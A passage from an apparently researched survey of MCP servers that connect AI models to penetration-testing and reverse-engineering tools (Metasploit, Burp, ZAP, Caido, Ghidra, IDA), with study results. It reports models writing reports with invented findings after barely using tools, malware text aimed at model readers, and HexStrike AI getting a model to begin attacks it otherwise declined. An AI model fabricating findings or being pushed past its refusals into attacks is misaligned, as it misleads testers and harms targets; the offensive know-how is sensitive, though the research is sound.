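These results are too limited to rank the models. The paper gives one outcome per model and target, and Ezetta and Feng say they have not done a comprehensive evaluation. Both flaws are common teaching examples, so the models had probably seen explanations of how to exploit them. All four models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The researchers did not repeat the tests without the Metasploit server, so the study does not show how much the server contributed.

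An unrelated system, also called *PentestMCP*, was tested on more than a hundred real vulnerabilities. It combines several agents with MCP tools and a component that retrieves reference material. With GPT-4.1, its average success rates were 87.3% for information gathering, 62.3% for finding vulnerabilities and 56.6% for exploitation. These rates are for the whole framework, so they do not isolate the effect of any one server. They suggest that the steps after reconnaissance remain difficult on a much larger set of targets.

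### PentestChain's fixed list of exploits

*PentestChain* (Patel, Almaiah and colleagues, 2026) takes most of these decisions away from the model. It describes a penetration-testing system designed to work with small, free models and built around a list of 41 entries. Each entry links a port number and a piece of text, usually the exact version that Nmap reports, to a Metasploit exploit and payload. When a service on the target matches an entry, ordinary code configures the exploit without calling the model. If nothing matches, the system prompts the model for a suggestion and checks that it is a valid module.

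The list is part of a ten-phase pipeline that runs from network discovery to the final report. The pipeline uses the model for nine limited tasks, such as ranking CVEs and writing repair advice. The system first tries a small local model, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and then two free cloud services. If they all fail, it falls back on fixed rules.

An MCP server with eleven tools lets an outside host operate the pipeline. These tools are higher-level than those of Ezetta and Feng, in that the host can request a full scan or retrieve a report in one call and the pipeline handles the steps in between.

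Patel and colleagues ran the system ten times on five targets. Where there was more than one run, most figures in the table are averages.

| Target | Runs | Open ports | CVEs | Exploits reported as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine | 4 | 26.8 | 34 | 12 |
| OWASP Broken Web Applications, also Linux | 2 | 10 | 85 | 3 |
| Windows 7 | 2 | 422.5 | 44 | 1 |
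| bWAPP, a vulnerable web application | 1 | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| Contemporary Debian Linux server | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The Windows average combines very different results. The first run had two successful exploits, including EternalBlue, and the second had none. Patel and colleagues suspect that the firewall's state differed between the runs.

They define success as an open session, but some of their counts don't seem to fit that definition. Their breakdown of a representative run on Metasploitable 2 lists five services that gave them a session, not twelve. On the OWASP machine, the list produced three exploit scripts, and the table reports three confirmed exploits. But one of the scripts was EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, which could hardly have worked on a Linux machine. Some of the "confirmed" exploits may therefore be matches that never opened a session. The selection of EternalBlue also shows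 that the fixed list can choose an exploit for the wrong operating system if the port and the text happen to match.

The paper's main result is that all ten runs cost nothing in API fees, compared with the $3.52 per run that an earlier study measured for a GPT-4 agent. The paper acknowledges that this follows from the design, because the system never calls a paid service. The figure also leaves out hardware and electricity, and the local model is slow. An average run on Metasploitable 2 made about 77 calls to the model at 16 seconds each. Made one after another, these calls would take almost 21 minutes, nearly the whole average run time of 21.7 minutes.

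On the Debian server, the system found three services and seven CVEs, one of them critical, but nothing matched its 41-entry list and no session opened. Patel and colleagues consider this the correct outcome for a largely patched machine. It is weak evidence of good judgement, though, because the list covers less than 1% of Metasploit's modules and would also produce no match on a vulnerable machine if it lacked the right exploit.

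Patel and colleagues claim that PentestChain is about as effective as systems that use expensive models, but they have not yet run the benchmarks and direct comparisons that could support this. They also plan to run the pipeline without the list and expect the small model to exploit far fewer services.

*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) offers some support for that expectation. It describes tests in which a small local model had to choose its own commands against Metasploitable 2. Nmap reliably found the open services, and the surrounding software turned its output into structured findings. The model then often made syntax errors, used tools that did not fit the service, or repeated commands that had already failed, and it gained shell access in a limited number of tasks. The comparison is loose because the model and the software differ from PentestChain's, but the small model had most trouble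 with the choices that PentestChain's list fixes in advance.

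## Servers for Burp Suite and other web proxies

Metasploit's library covers known flaws in widely used software. Most companies also run web applications that their own programmers wrote, and these rarely have CVEs or ready-made exploits. To find their flaws, a tester has to study how they respond to requests. Testers and criminals usually do this with an intercepting proxy such as Burp Suite.

### What a proxy records

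When a patient opens her record on a clinic's website, her browser sends a request with the page's address and usually a cookie, which is text that identifies her logged-in session. The site responds with the page or the data. An intercepting proxy keeps a copy of the request and the response. The connection is normally encrypted, so the tester sets the browser to trust a certificate from the proxy, which lets the proxy read the traffic.

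A model with access to these copies can take a request that the application is known to accept and change one part of it, instead of guessing the format. It can work inside a session that a person opened, even if the login needed a code from a phone. It can also search the history, for example for every request that contains a customer number.

The proxy's record also helps human testers. Bouchard (2026) notes in *Agentic Pentesting with MCP* that when an agent sends web requests from its own scripts, the traffic exists only in a chat or a terminal. A tester who wants to repeat an exploit has to prompt the model again and hope that it rebuilds the same request. If the requests go through a proxy, a colleague can open the history and resend them. Bouchard was writing for the maker of Caido, a competitor of Burp, but this advantage applies to any proxy.

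### PortSwigger's own server

PortSwigger, which makes Burp, offers its MCP server as an extension that runs inside Burp. According to PortSwigger's *Burp Suite MCP Server Extension*, the server listens by default only on the tester's own machine.

Bouchard counts 11 tools that read from a Burp project and 11 that take actions. The first group lets the model read the history of web requests, requests the tester has saved for later, the text in the open editor, Burp's configuration and the scanner's findings. The README for kokomaru167's modified version, *Burp Suite MCP Server Extension*, also lists a tool that returns only the history items matching a text pattern.

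In the second group, two tools send a request the model has written and return the response. Others pass a request to Repeater, where a tester edits and resends single requests, or to Intruder, which sends many variations of one request. The model can also pause Burp's background tasks, change Burp's configuration, and create an address on Collaborator, a service that records whether the target contacts that address. Such contact reveals flaws that don't visibly affect the response.

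The extension works in both the free Community edition and the Professional edition, which costs $499 per user a year according to Kinescope's *PortSwigger 2026*. Professional adds the scanner, Collaborator and the full version of Intruder. In Community, the list of tools the model receives leaves out those that need Professional, according to *Burp Suite MCP Server Extension*, bsysop's README for another modified version. By contrast, an unofficial *Burp Suite MCP Server* lists tools for the history and the site map, although the Burp interface it uses cannot supply either.

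Even in Professional, the official server can read the scanner's findings but has no tool to start a scan. Both modified versions add one. PortSwigger provides scan control in a separate server for Burp Suite DAST, its product for scanning many applications automatically. PortSwigger's *DAST 2026.8.2* (2026) says actions that change something through this server require confirmation.

The Burp extension can ask the tester to approve outgoing requests, and it has separate approvals for reading the history, the saved requests and the configuration. The tester can also exempt chosen targets from approval, and a separate switch controls the tools that edit the configuration. These settings give finer control than Rapid7's single setting for all of Metasploit's dangerous tools. Approvals for reading make sense because the history may contain passwords, working cookies and customers' data, which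 the host sends to the model's provider. PortSwigger's listing for the extension warns that the outside tool's data policies then apply.

In July 2026, PortSwigger added its own agent, Burp AT, to Burp Suite Professional. PortSwigger's *Professional / Community 2026.7.1* (2026) describes three modes, ranging from per-tool permissions to autonomous work in which only a few high-impact tools need approval. An enterprise version followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *PortSwigger’s Burp AT lets enterprises delegate pentests with defined limits* (2026), Burp itself enforces the permitted scope rather than relying on the model to respect it. PortSwigger claims that an agent gets more consistent results and uses fewer tokens with Burp's tools than with improvised ones. This is plausible, but the release notes contain no measurements.

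### ZAP and Caido

ZAP is a free, open-source proxy and scanner. In April, ZAP (2026) released an alpha version of its MCP server with 14 tools. Most of them start, stop or check a scan or a spider, which maps a site by following its links. The server also offers data as MCP resources, which the host can read without a tool call. These include the scanner's alerts and the full request and response for any history entry. However, the history summary gives only the number of entries, no tool sends a request that the model has written, and the first release did not directly support logging in to the target. The server therefore suits a tester who wants to run a standard scan and have the model explain the results.

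Independent developers have built servers with more features. *mcp-server-zap* has about 37 tools, including a text search. *MCP ZAP Server* can give ZAP a login profile for the target, so the password never has to appear in a prompt.

The Caido server that Bouchard describes was written by a community developer, c0tton-fluff. It has 29 tools for reading and 35 for acting, so at the earlier estimate of 200 tokens per definition it uses 12,800 tokens, compared with 4,400 for the 22 Burp tools. The extra tools let the model do more of the bookkeeping. Bouchard suggests having it explore an application and group the requests by subject, such as users or comments, with separate entries for creating, reading, changing and deleting each. He considers Burp's approvals better but Caido's coverage wider.

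| | PortSwigger's Burp server | ZAP's server | Community Caido server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 22 | 14, plus 10 resources | 64 |
| Reads recorded requests and responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sends requests the model has written | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starts a vulnerability scan | No | Yes | None listed |
| Approval before a call | In Burp and in the host | Left to the host | Left to the host |

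Testers also use proxies to look for flaws in MCP servers themselves. *MCP in Burp Suite* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) presents a Burp extension that lists an MCP server's tools and turns each into a request that the tester can edit and resend. ZAP (2026) added a similar import function in May. A person can do this kind of test entirely without a model.

### Adding a browser

A proxy records only the traffic that passes through it, so somebody has to use the application first. A model can request pages directly, but many applications assemble their pages with scripts that run in the browser. Browser automation servers let the model control a browser that runs these scripts. Microsoft's Playwright MCP gives the model the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels, instead of a screenshot, as *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains. The model chooses an element from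 the outline and clicks it or types into it.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists 21 Playwright tools, one of which reads the page's network requests, so a browser server overlaps a little with a proxy. The two are more useful together. If the tester routes the browser through Burp, the model can click through the application like an ordinary user, then find the resulting requests in Burp's history and change them. The browser also helps confirm flaws that take effect only when a page's scripts run.

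### Can one patient read another's records?

Suppose a tester has permission to test the clinic's website and asks the model whether one patient can read another's records. The tester creates accounts for two invented patients, Anna and Ben, then logs in to each account through the proxy and opens that patient's record.

The model searches the history and finds the two requests. They differ only in the cookie and a number, 1041 for Anna and 1058 for Ben. The model infers that the cookie identifies the patient and the number identifies the record, and it sends a third request with Anna's cookie and Ben's number.

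| Request | Cookie | Record number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded from Anna's session | Anna's | 1041 | Anna's record |
| Recorded from Ben's session | Ben's | 1058 | Ben's record |
| Sent by the model | Anna's | 1058 | To be tested |

If the site denies the request, at least this request is protected. If it returns Ben's record, the site probably has a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization. Other responses are harder to interpret. The site may ignore the number and return Anna's own record, or return Ben's name without his diagnosis, so the model has to compare the content with the copy from Ben's session.

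Ordinary software can do much of this. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) presents a scanner that finds the objects belonging to each of two accounts, requests one account's objects while logged in as the other, and compares the result with the owner's copy. The scanner needs a machine-readable description of the application's interface and at least two accounts that the tester controls.

A scanner cannot determine from the traffic who is supposed to have access. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) defines broken access control as a gap between what the code allows and the policy that the designers or the business intended. If Anna is Ben's mother and the clinic lets parents read their children's records, the third response is correct, though the clinic may have a different rule if Ben is sixteen. A scanner that only compares responses would report a leak, while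 a model that finds a "family members" page can flag the possibility of parental access for the tester to confirm.

Choosing what to test also requires some understanding of the application. The clinic might protect the record but not the X-ray attached to it, or not a staff function that the patient's pages never link to. Requests that change or delete data need more care, because a successful test could damage a real patient's record.

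Mistakes of this kind are common and can be serious. They are a form of broken access control, which has topped the OWASP list of web application risks since 2021, according to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026). In November 2025, such a flaw at the machine-learning conference ICLR exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, according to *ABSENTIA* (2026). That paper presents a system that uses language models to look for these flaws in source code. The system found 19 of the 30 known flaws it was tested on, but only 51% of its reports were correct. CodeQL and Semgrep, two established code scanners, found none of the 30.

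A stronger model doesn't necessarily do better. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known IDOR flaws it found in source code, although its precision was in the upper half. Semgrep sells a competing product, and neither test involved a proxy.

### Where the method breaks down

A project's history can be far larger than the model's context. Burp's history tools return results in batches and cut each item at 5,000 characters, or about 1,250 tokens. At that size, 160 items would fill a 200,000-token context. Scanner findings can be even larger, because the original tool returns every finding the project has accumulated. bsysop reports that this can reach tens of megabytes, and ten megabytes is about 2.5 million tokens. His version cuts each finding to 5,000 characters and lets the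 model filter by host and severity.

But cutting a response can hide the evidence. If the clinic's page starts with a long menu and the diagnosis comes after the 5,000th character, Anna's and Ben's pages may look the same. *When measuring an AI's security capability* (2026), a blog post, reports that Claude Sonnet solved two of five database-attack exercises with 30 steps and responses limited to 6K. The blogger then reran the three failed exercises with 100 steps and a 16K limit, and the model solved two more. Both limits changed and the model got a second try, so it is unclear how much the longer responses helped.

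Expired sessions can make an unsafe site look safe. If Anna's session has ended, the third request returns a login page, which the model may mistake for a refusal. To rule this out, the model can request Anna's own record again with the same cookie. Some servers help keep sessions alive. *burp mcp*, a community server, lets the model use Burp's session-handling rules and recorded sequences of requests. go-appsec's *toolbox* (2026) has the person log in and the agent do the probing.

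False positives are a long-standing problem in testing access control. When PortSwigger added AI features to Burp in March 2025, access-control flaws were the first class for which it chose to reduce false positives. A model may, for example, report a leak when the page is public, which it could check by repeating the request without a cookie. *Suspected Until Inspected* notes that when models audit source code, their verdicts change from run to run and they flag code that is already fixed. People also misclassify these flaws. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) found that labels on HackerOne bug-bounty reports often did not match the confirmed flaws.

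Some flaws break only a business rule. For example, a shop may let a customer use a single-use discount code twice, and each request will look normal. Unless the tester or the site's pages explain the rule, the model has no basis for flagging the second use. PortSwigger said in an October 2025 press release on Business Wire that human skill was still essential for access control and business logic. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells its tools to human testers, and models have improved since then, but even a better model needs to be given the rule.

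### Tests of models with a proxy

No published controlled test appears to compare a model with and without a proxy's MCP server, so the server's contribution remains unknown. The most favourable result comes from a blogger, azisaz, who connected Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a browser through Playwright MCP and routed the traffic through Burp. The model solved both practice exams for PortSwigger's professional certificate, in about 40 and 25 minutes. Each exam required three linked attacks, ending with control of the target server. The model had already completed 25 of PortSwigger's training exercises. The blogger did not run a comparison without Burp, and the model may have seen solutions in training because the exercises are public.

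*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. Six models operated a Kali desktop by mouse and keyboard, with Burp among more than 20 available tools, and tried to solve 36 web challenges in at most 30 steps each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving four (11%), and three models solved none. Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshots did not raise the average. Ren and colleagues concluded that the agents' main limitations were weak planning and poor tool use. These models are much older than Sonnet 4.6, and they had to operate Burp through its graphical interface, without an MCP server to give them the history as text.

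## Servers for Ghidra, IDA and other reverse-engineering tools

Analysts use Ghidra and IDA to work out what a compiled program does, such as a suspicious email attachment or the software from a router. This work, called reverse engineering, consists largely of reading code and naming functions and variables, and MCP servers let a model do both.

### Reading and renaming

Compilers drop a program's comments and usually its variable names, and developers often remove the function names before release. The disassembler then gives each function a placeholder name based on its address, so the model starts with a list of names like `sub_401200`.

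The model can retrieve the decompiled code of any function on the list. It can also retrieve the program's strings (text such as error messages) and cross-references, which show where the program calls a function or uses a piece of data. The disassembler also infers types, such as whether a value is a whole number or the address of some text.

Suppose an analyst wants to know why an old accounting program rejects certain dates. The model searches the strings for "invalid date", follows a cross-reference to the function that displays the message, and decompiles that function. Another cross-reference leads to its caller, which probably contains the check. This way, the model has to read only a few of what may be thousands of functions.

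Models usually work from decompiled code rather than processor instructions. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found this in its review of agents, most of which used Ghidra or IDA.

The model can also write to the database in which the disassembler keeps its analysis. It can rename functions and variables, add comments and correct types. These changes make the next function easier to read. Two functions from a text editor might look like this:

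```c
int sub_401200(char *a1)
{
  int v1 = 0;
  while ( *a1 )
  {
    if ( *a1 == 32 )
      ++v1;
    ++a1;
  }
  return v1 + 1;
}

int sub_401260(char *a1, int a2)
{
  return (sub_401200(a1) + a2 - 1) / a2;
}
```

The second function means little on its own. The first goes through a text one character at a time, counts the characters with code 32, which is a space, and adds one. The result is roughly the number of words, so the model renames the function `count_words`. The new name then appears wherever the program calls that function, and the second function turns out to divide a number of words by `a2` and round up. If `a2` is the number of words that fit on a page, the function becomes:

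```c
int pages_needed(char *text, int words_per_page)
{
  return (count_words(text) + words_per_page - 1) / words_per_page;
}
```

Any function that calls `pages_needed` is now easier to read too. Defining types helps in the same way. Once the model has defined the layout of a customer order, the decompiler can show `order->quantity` instead of `*(int *)(a1 + 24)`.

The names stay in the database after the host shortens the conversation, much like the stored results in puffert's Kali server. A person can also open the database later and continue from there.

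### The main public servers

The developer LaurieWired created the GhidraMCP repository on 23 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *LaurieWired/GhidraMCP*. The server decompiles functions, renames them, and lists the program's classes, imports and exports. One part of the server runs inside Ghidra, and a small bridge program passes the host's calls to it, as the configuration in *MCP Server for Ghidra* shows. The analyst keeps Ghidra open and can see function names change.

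Several other projects have nearly the same name. One *GhidraMCP* has 70 tools. bethington's ghidra-mcp has 193 according to Conare's *Ghidra MCP Server* and 251 according to *ghidra mcp*, a copy of the project's README. At the earlier estimate of 200 tokens per definition, 251 tools would take about 50,000 tokens. The project's batch operations let the model, for example, rename many variables in one call. Conare's page claims they reduce the overhead of calls by 93%.

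*ReVa*, another Ghidra server, gives the model a variety of small tools. Its developers say this design limits "context rot", the tendency of models to perform worse as their context fills up.

The best-known server for IDA is mrexodia's ida-pro-mcp. It requires the paid version of IDA, according to *IDA Pro MCP*. An early list of its tools in *IDA Pro MCP* includes one that returns the function the analyst has selected, so she can ask about it. Another converts numbers between formats, presumably because models make mistakes doing this themselves.

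IDA can also run as a library without a window, which suits unattended work. ida-pro-mcp works with or without a window. *IDA MCP Server*, a separate project, runs only without one and can keep several databases open at once, which would help when comparing versions of a program. *PyGhidra-MCP* offers Ghidra from the command line.

In *What's new?*, IDA's maker, Hex-Rays, documents two ways to connect a model. One uses a community-maintained MCP server, and in the other the agent writes and runs its own scripts for the IDA library. Such scripts have the same strengths and weaknesses as a passthrough tool. These options may be changing, because one version of the *IDA Pro MCP* README recommends an official Hex-Rays server instead.

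Binary Ninja, a commercial disassembler, and radare2, a free one that runs in a terminal, also have MCP servers. As with other command-line programs, a server for radare2 probably adds little access, because agents can already run it through a shell. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (2026) gave their agents both radare2 and Ghidra that way.

| Server | Works with | Tools | Operation | Notable feature |
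|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhidraMCP (LaurieWired) | Ghidra | Not stated | Graphical | Basic reading and renaming |
| ghidra-mcp (bethington) | Ghidra | 193 or 251 | Graphical or unattended | Batch changes, debugger |
| ReVa | Ghidra | Not stated | Ghidra extension | Small tools for long analyses |
| PyGhidra-MCP | Ghidra | Not stated | Command line | Access to Ghidra through Python |
| ida-pro-mcp (mrexodia) | IDA | 61 in one study | Graphical or unattended | Optional debugger |
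| IDA MCP Server | IDA | Not stated | Unattended | Several databases at once |

Most of these servers have tools that read the analysis database and tools that write to it. If a tool writes a wrong name, it does no damage outside the database, although it may replace a name that the analyst chose. A few tools can do more than rename things. For example, the variant *IDA Pro MCP Fusion* can patch instructions, start a program in a debugger, pause it, and read or change its memory.

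A debugger can reveal things that are hard to see in the code, such as a web address that the program decrypts just before use. But it runs the program, so an analyst debugging malware needs an isolated machine. ida-pro-mcp treats its debugger functions as unsafe, and the user has to enable them separately. bethington's server also offers emulation, which runs pieces of code on a simulated processor.

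### Nine models and 48 people

Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of such a server in *Humans vs. Machines*. They connected nine models to IDA through ida-pro-mcp and gave them two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One, RPC, uses a custom network protocol, and the other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager. Solving either involves finding and combining weaknesses, so the test covers some vulnerability discovery as well as reading code. Neither the people nor the models could use a debugger.

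Each model analysed each program five times and wrote a report. GPT-5.1 scored the reports on seven points that an analyst should have understood, and it agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 decisions. The human reference group was the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program.

| | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
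| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Three models did about as well as the best people, and statistical tests ruled out a deficit of more than one point. The models averaged 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the best people. One of the three, Kimi K3, has open weights but is too large for ordinary hardware.

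These results provide little evidence about large programs. Both programs appear to have had only a few dozen functions, based on the percentages Doria and colleagues report for how much of each program the models read. Both programs and their source code were also public before some of the models' training ended, so those models may have been trained on them.

The researchers then removed the server and put the whole program into the prompt as decompiled code. With IDA's output, the six open-weight models gained an average of 2.7 points on RPC and 1.4 on Secrets. Gemma 4 rose from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC, which matches the best human scores. The model could evidently understand the code but had trouble retrieving it through 61 tools. The three proprietary models showed no significant change as a group.

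The logs help explain the difference. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made no more than two useful tool calls and then wrote a full report with invented findings. All of these runs came from open-weight models. An analyst who sees only the report might not notice that the findings are invented, so she should check whether the model opened the functions it describes.

Pasting in the code is not always better. GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did worse on Secrets when they received the whole program decompiled by r2dec, a decompiler for radare2, than when they used IDA through the server. That comparison changes both the decompiler and the method, so either could be responsible. Putting raw disassembly into the prompt produced no reliable improvement across the nine models.

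### Whether renaming helps the model

The best-performing agents in this study never renamed anything or wrote a comment, although the server had tools for both. On RPC, when one of the best people opened a function, they had opened it before about 86% of the time, compared with 8% for the three strongest models. A person forgets the details of a function and needs a good name as a reminder, while a model with enough context still has the full text.

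In another experiment, Doria and colleagues changed the server to return the original source code, with all its names and types, instead of decompiled code. Scores rose by an average of 0.8 points on RPC and 0.6 on Secrets, which gives an idea of how much perfect renaming could achieve. The increase for the proprietary models was not statistically significant.

But the three strongest models read much less when the names were good. The share of functions they looked at fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, with no loss of understanding. This saves a few calls on a small program, but it could affect whether a model finds what it is looking for in a program too large to read in full. The study did not test that, and a model's own names would be less accurate than the original programmer's.

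### Two million tokens

Suppose a program has 5,000 functions and each takes 400 tokens when decompiled. The whole program then takes

5,000 functions × 400 tokens = 2,000,000 tokens,

or twice a one-million-token context and ten times a 200,000-token one. Disassembly would take about four million, because Doria and colleagues found that it is roughly twice as long as decompiled code. Even the list of functions is a problem. At 15 tokens per entry it takes 75,000 tokens, and *ida pro mcp*, an older copy of mrexodia's README, describes a tool that returns the list in pages.

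Programs of this size are common on Windows. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and counted the tokens. They found that 39.1% of the Windows applications were too large for models with a context of at least one million tokens, compared with only 1.9% of the programs that come with Linux. Two thirds of the Windows applications were too large for models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers left out programs that hide their code in a wrapper, as malware often does.

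A model that cannot read all of the code has to choose which functions to read. Reading 250 of the 5,000 functions would take 100,000 tokens, and the result would depend on which ones it chose. In malware, strings and imports often point to the interesting parts, such as the code that contacts a server. Choosing well is probably harder when looking for an unknown vulnerability, which may be in a function with nothing unusual about it. The test on two small programs hardly measured how well models choose, since the strongest models could read nearly all of the code.

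### Misleading code and names

Many different source programs compile to the same instructions, so a decompiler's output is a likely guess at the original source. The guess is sometimes wrong, and the output looks just as tidy when it is.

The type of a number is a typical example. A decompiler that shows the wrong type can hide a serious flaw or suggest one that does not exist. Suppose a program accepts a message only if its length is less than 100. The check works if the length is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. If the length is signed, −1 passes the check, and a later step may treat it as an enormous positive number and copy far too much data. The processor instructions usually settle the question, because they differ for signed and unsigned comparisons, but the model has to check them.

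*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Nishizaka and colleagues of three commercial agents. The study listed four causes of failure: too much trust in observations, bias from training, limited context and sticking to a plan that was not working. David and Gervais prompt their models to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis, but do not test whether this instruction helps.

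The names a model gives to functions can also mislead it later. The `count_words` function above counts spaces and adds one, so it returns 1 for an empty text and counts a double space as an extra word. After the renaming, a model that reads only `pages_needed` can't see either error. Analysts looking for flaws care about such differences between what a function does and what somebody thought it did. If the name is saved to the database, later sessions and other analysts inherit the mistake. A comment that separates what the code does from what the model guesses would limit the damage.

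Obfuscation makes these problems worse because it is meant to make the analyst misread the program. A developer may add branches that the program never takes, or encrypt important data and decrypt it only while the program runs. A disassembler that only reads the file then shows misleading code or leaves out the important parts.

CrackMeBench includes small, harmless examples of both. Each of its 20 programs accepts a certain password, key or file, which the agent has to produce. David and Gervais wrote templates for twelve of the programs and took the other eight from public collections. They gave each of three models five minutes and three submissions per program.

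| Model | Generated programs solved | Public programs solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |

GPT-5.5 solved both the program with misleading branches and the one with encrypted data. Opus 4.7 solved the second but ran out of time on the first. Among the generated programs, GPT-5.5 failed only on one written in Rust, which had no deliberate obfuscation. Rust adds a lot of its own code to a program, which can make the relevant function hard to find.

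A second or third submission never corrected a wrong first one. Time was a more serious constraint. Kimi K2 used an average of 299 of the 300 seconds on the public programs, and some agents found the right part of the code but kept exploring until time ran out. So these scores probably underestimate what the models could do in an hour, which would still be quick for a person.

### Where analyses stall

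Benkraouda and colleagues collected more data on where runs fail. They gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families the same scaffold and tools and had them attempt 88 reverse-engineering CTF challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62%. The researchers also recorded which analysis steps each run completed, using fixed rules for the mechanical steps and a language model for those that require understanding.

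On the harder of the two collections, the model opened the program and followed its general structure about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but it understood the details less often. It recognised the program's main algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones, and worked out the conditions for a valid answer in 49% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones. It still wrote a program to calculate the answer in 54% of the failed runs.

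When the spending limit was raised from $3 to $5 per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved only 14% of the challenges it had failed with the original prompt. It might have solved some of those on a second attempt even without the higher limit, because the main results rest on one attempt per challenge. Failed runs repeated commands and reread the same code more often than successful ones, which suggests that another tool for reading code would not have helped much.

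Opus 4.7 solved some challenges without analysis. When Benkraouda and colleagues gave it only the challenge descriptions, it produced the exact flag for two of the 27 easier challenges (7.4%) and for none in the harder collection. They also renamed challenges that three models had already solved, and the models then failed between 8% and 30% of those in the harder collection. Part of that drop may again be chance, and the models still solved most of the renamed challenges.

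### Malware analysis

A CTF challenge has one correct answer, but a malware analyst wants to know what the program does, which servers it contacts, how it survives a restart, and whether it belongs to a known family. A partial answer can be useful immediately. For example, if the model finds the address of the attacker's server, a company can block it before anyone understands the rest of the program.

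Malware authors also release many versions of the same program, and a server is well suited to the repeated work of analyzing them. The bethington server can copy names and comments from one version to the next by comparing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each function. This works only for functions whose hash has not changed, but it lets the analyst concentrate on the new or changed ones.

Hex-Rays publishes a complete walkthrough of malware analysis with Claude Code and the IDA library. In the title of an August 2025 post, Microsoft Research announced that its Project Ire "autonomously identifies malware at scale". *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites the post.

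The research on malware offers some support but does not measure what an MCP server contributes. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* describes LAMD, a framework that selects the relevant code for the model and detects malware more accurately than language models alone. Benkraouda and colleagues cite a study in which a prompt designed for malware scored 77%, compared with 49.5% for a general one. People also did better at reverse engineering when they worked with a model, according to the study from which Doria and colleagues took their human data.

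Confidentiality can limit the choice of model. A malware sample from a company's network may contain stolen documents or identify the victim, and the company may not want to send the sample's code to an outside provider. *OGhidra 3*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, connects Ghidra to models that run locally. The small models in the comparison with people did badly when they had to operate IDA themselves. Gemma 4's result on RPC suggests that for a short sample, an analyst may get better results by exporting all the decompiled code and giving it to a local model at once.

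Malware is also difficult input because its author may expect a model to read it. *When Binaries Talk Back* is about attacks on models that assist with reverse engineering. A program can contain any text its author chooses, and the strings tool passes that text to the model along with the program's genuine error messages.

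## What the tool interface adds to a model's results

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a model does with its tools. To find out what the tools contribute, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks without them, as Doria and colleagues did when they removed IDA's MCP server. Few researchers have made this comparison for hacking.

The claim that these servers make a model a better hacker can mean three different things:

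- Security tools help an agent that otherwise has only a shell.
- Typed tools work better than a shell in which the model types the same commands.
- MCP itself makes a difference.

Each needs its own evidence. A scaffold can have typed tools without MCP, and an MCP server can consist of a single passthrough tool.

### HexStrike AI in a code editor

*Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding HexStrike AI, the server with more than 150 tools, to Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent can already run shell commands. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and had to carry out 26 multi-stage attacks on an isolated network of three Linux machines, both with and without the server. After each run, a fixed check tested whether the attack had taken effect.

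The researchers counted how many tasks the agent completed and how many it began. A task counted as begun if the agent called at least one tool instead of refusing or only talking. They report the increases as percentages, but each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26, so they must be percentage points.

| | More tasks begun with HexStrike AI | More tasks completed with HexStrike AI |
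|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 21 (80.77 points) | 14 (53.85 points) |
| Five attempts per task | 17 (65.38 points) | 10 (38.46 points) |

The increases also limit the possible underlying rates. If HexStrike AI increased the number of tasks Cursor began in one attempt by 21, Cursor began at most five without it, and so completed at most five. With HexStrike AI, it completed between 14 and 19.

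This is a large effect, but much of it may come from the model's willingness to attempt the tasks rather than its ability to complete them. Without the server, Sonnet 4 did not start most of the tasks. Luo and colleagues also ran Cursor with Claude Opus 4.1 and no HexStrike AI, and that model started eight of the 26 tasks and completed seven. Opus 4.1 is a different model, but its result suggests that, with only what Cursor provides, the agent could complete most of the attacks it attempted.

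The distinction may not matter to someone who wants a reluctant model to attack a network, but the benefit of HexStrike AI could be much smaller than 14 tasks in 26 for a penetration tester whose model already cooperates. A test with a model that begins every task in both conditions would measure that benefit.

### A tool layer on top of a shell

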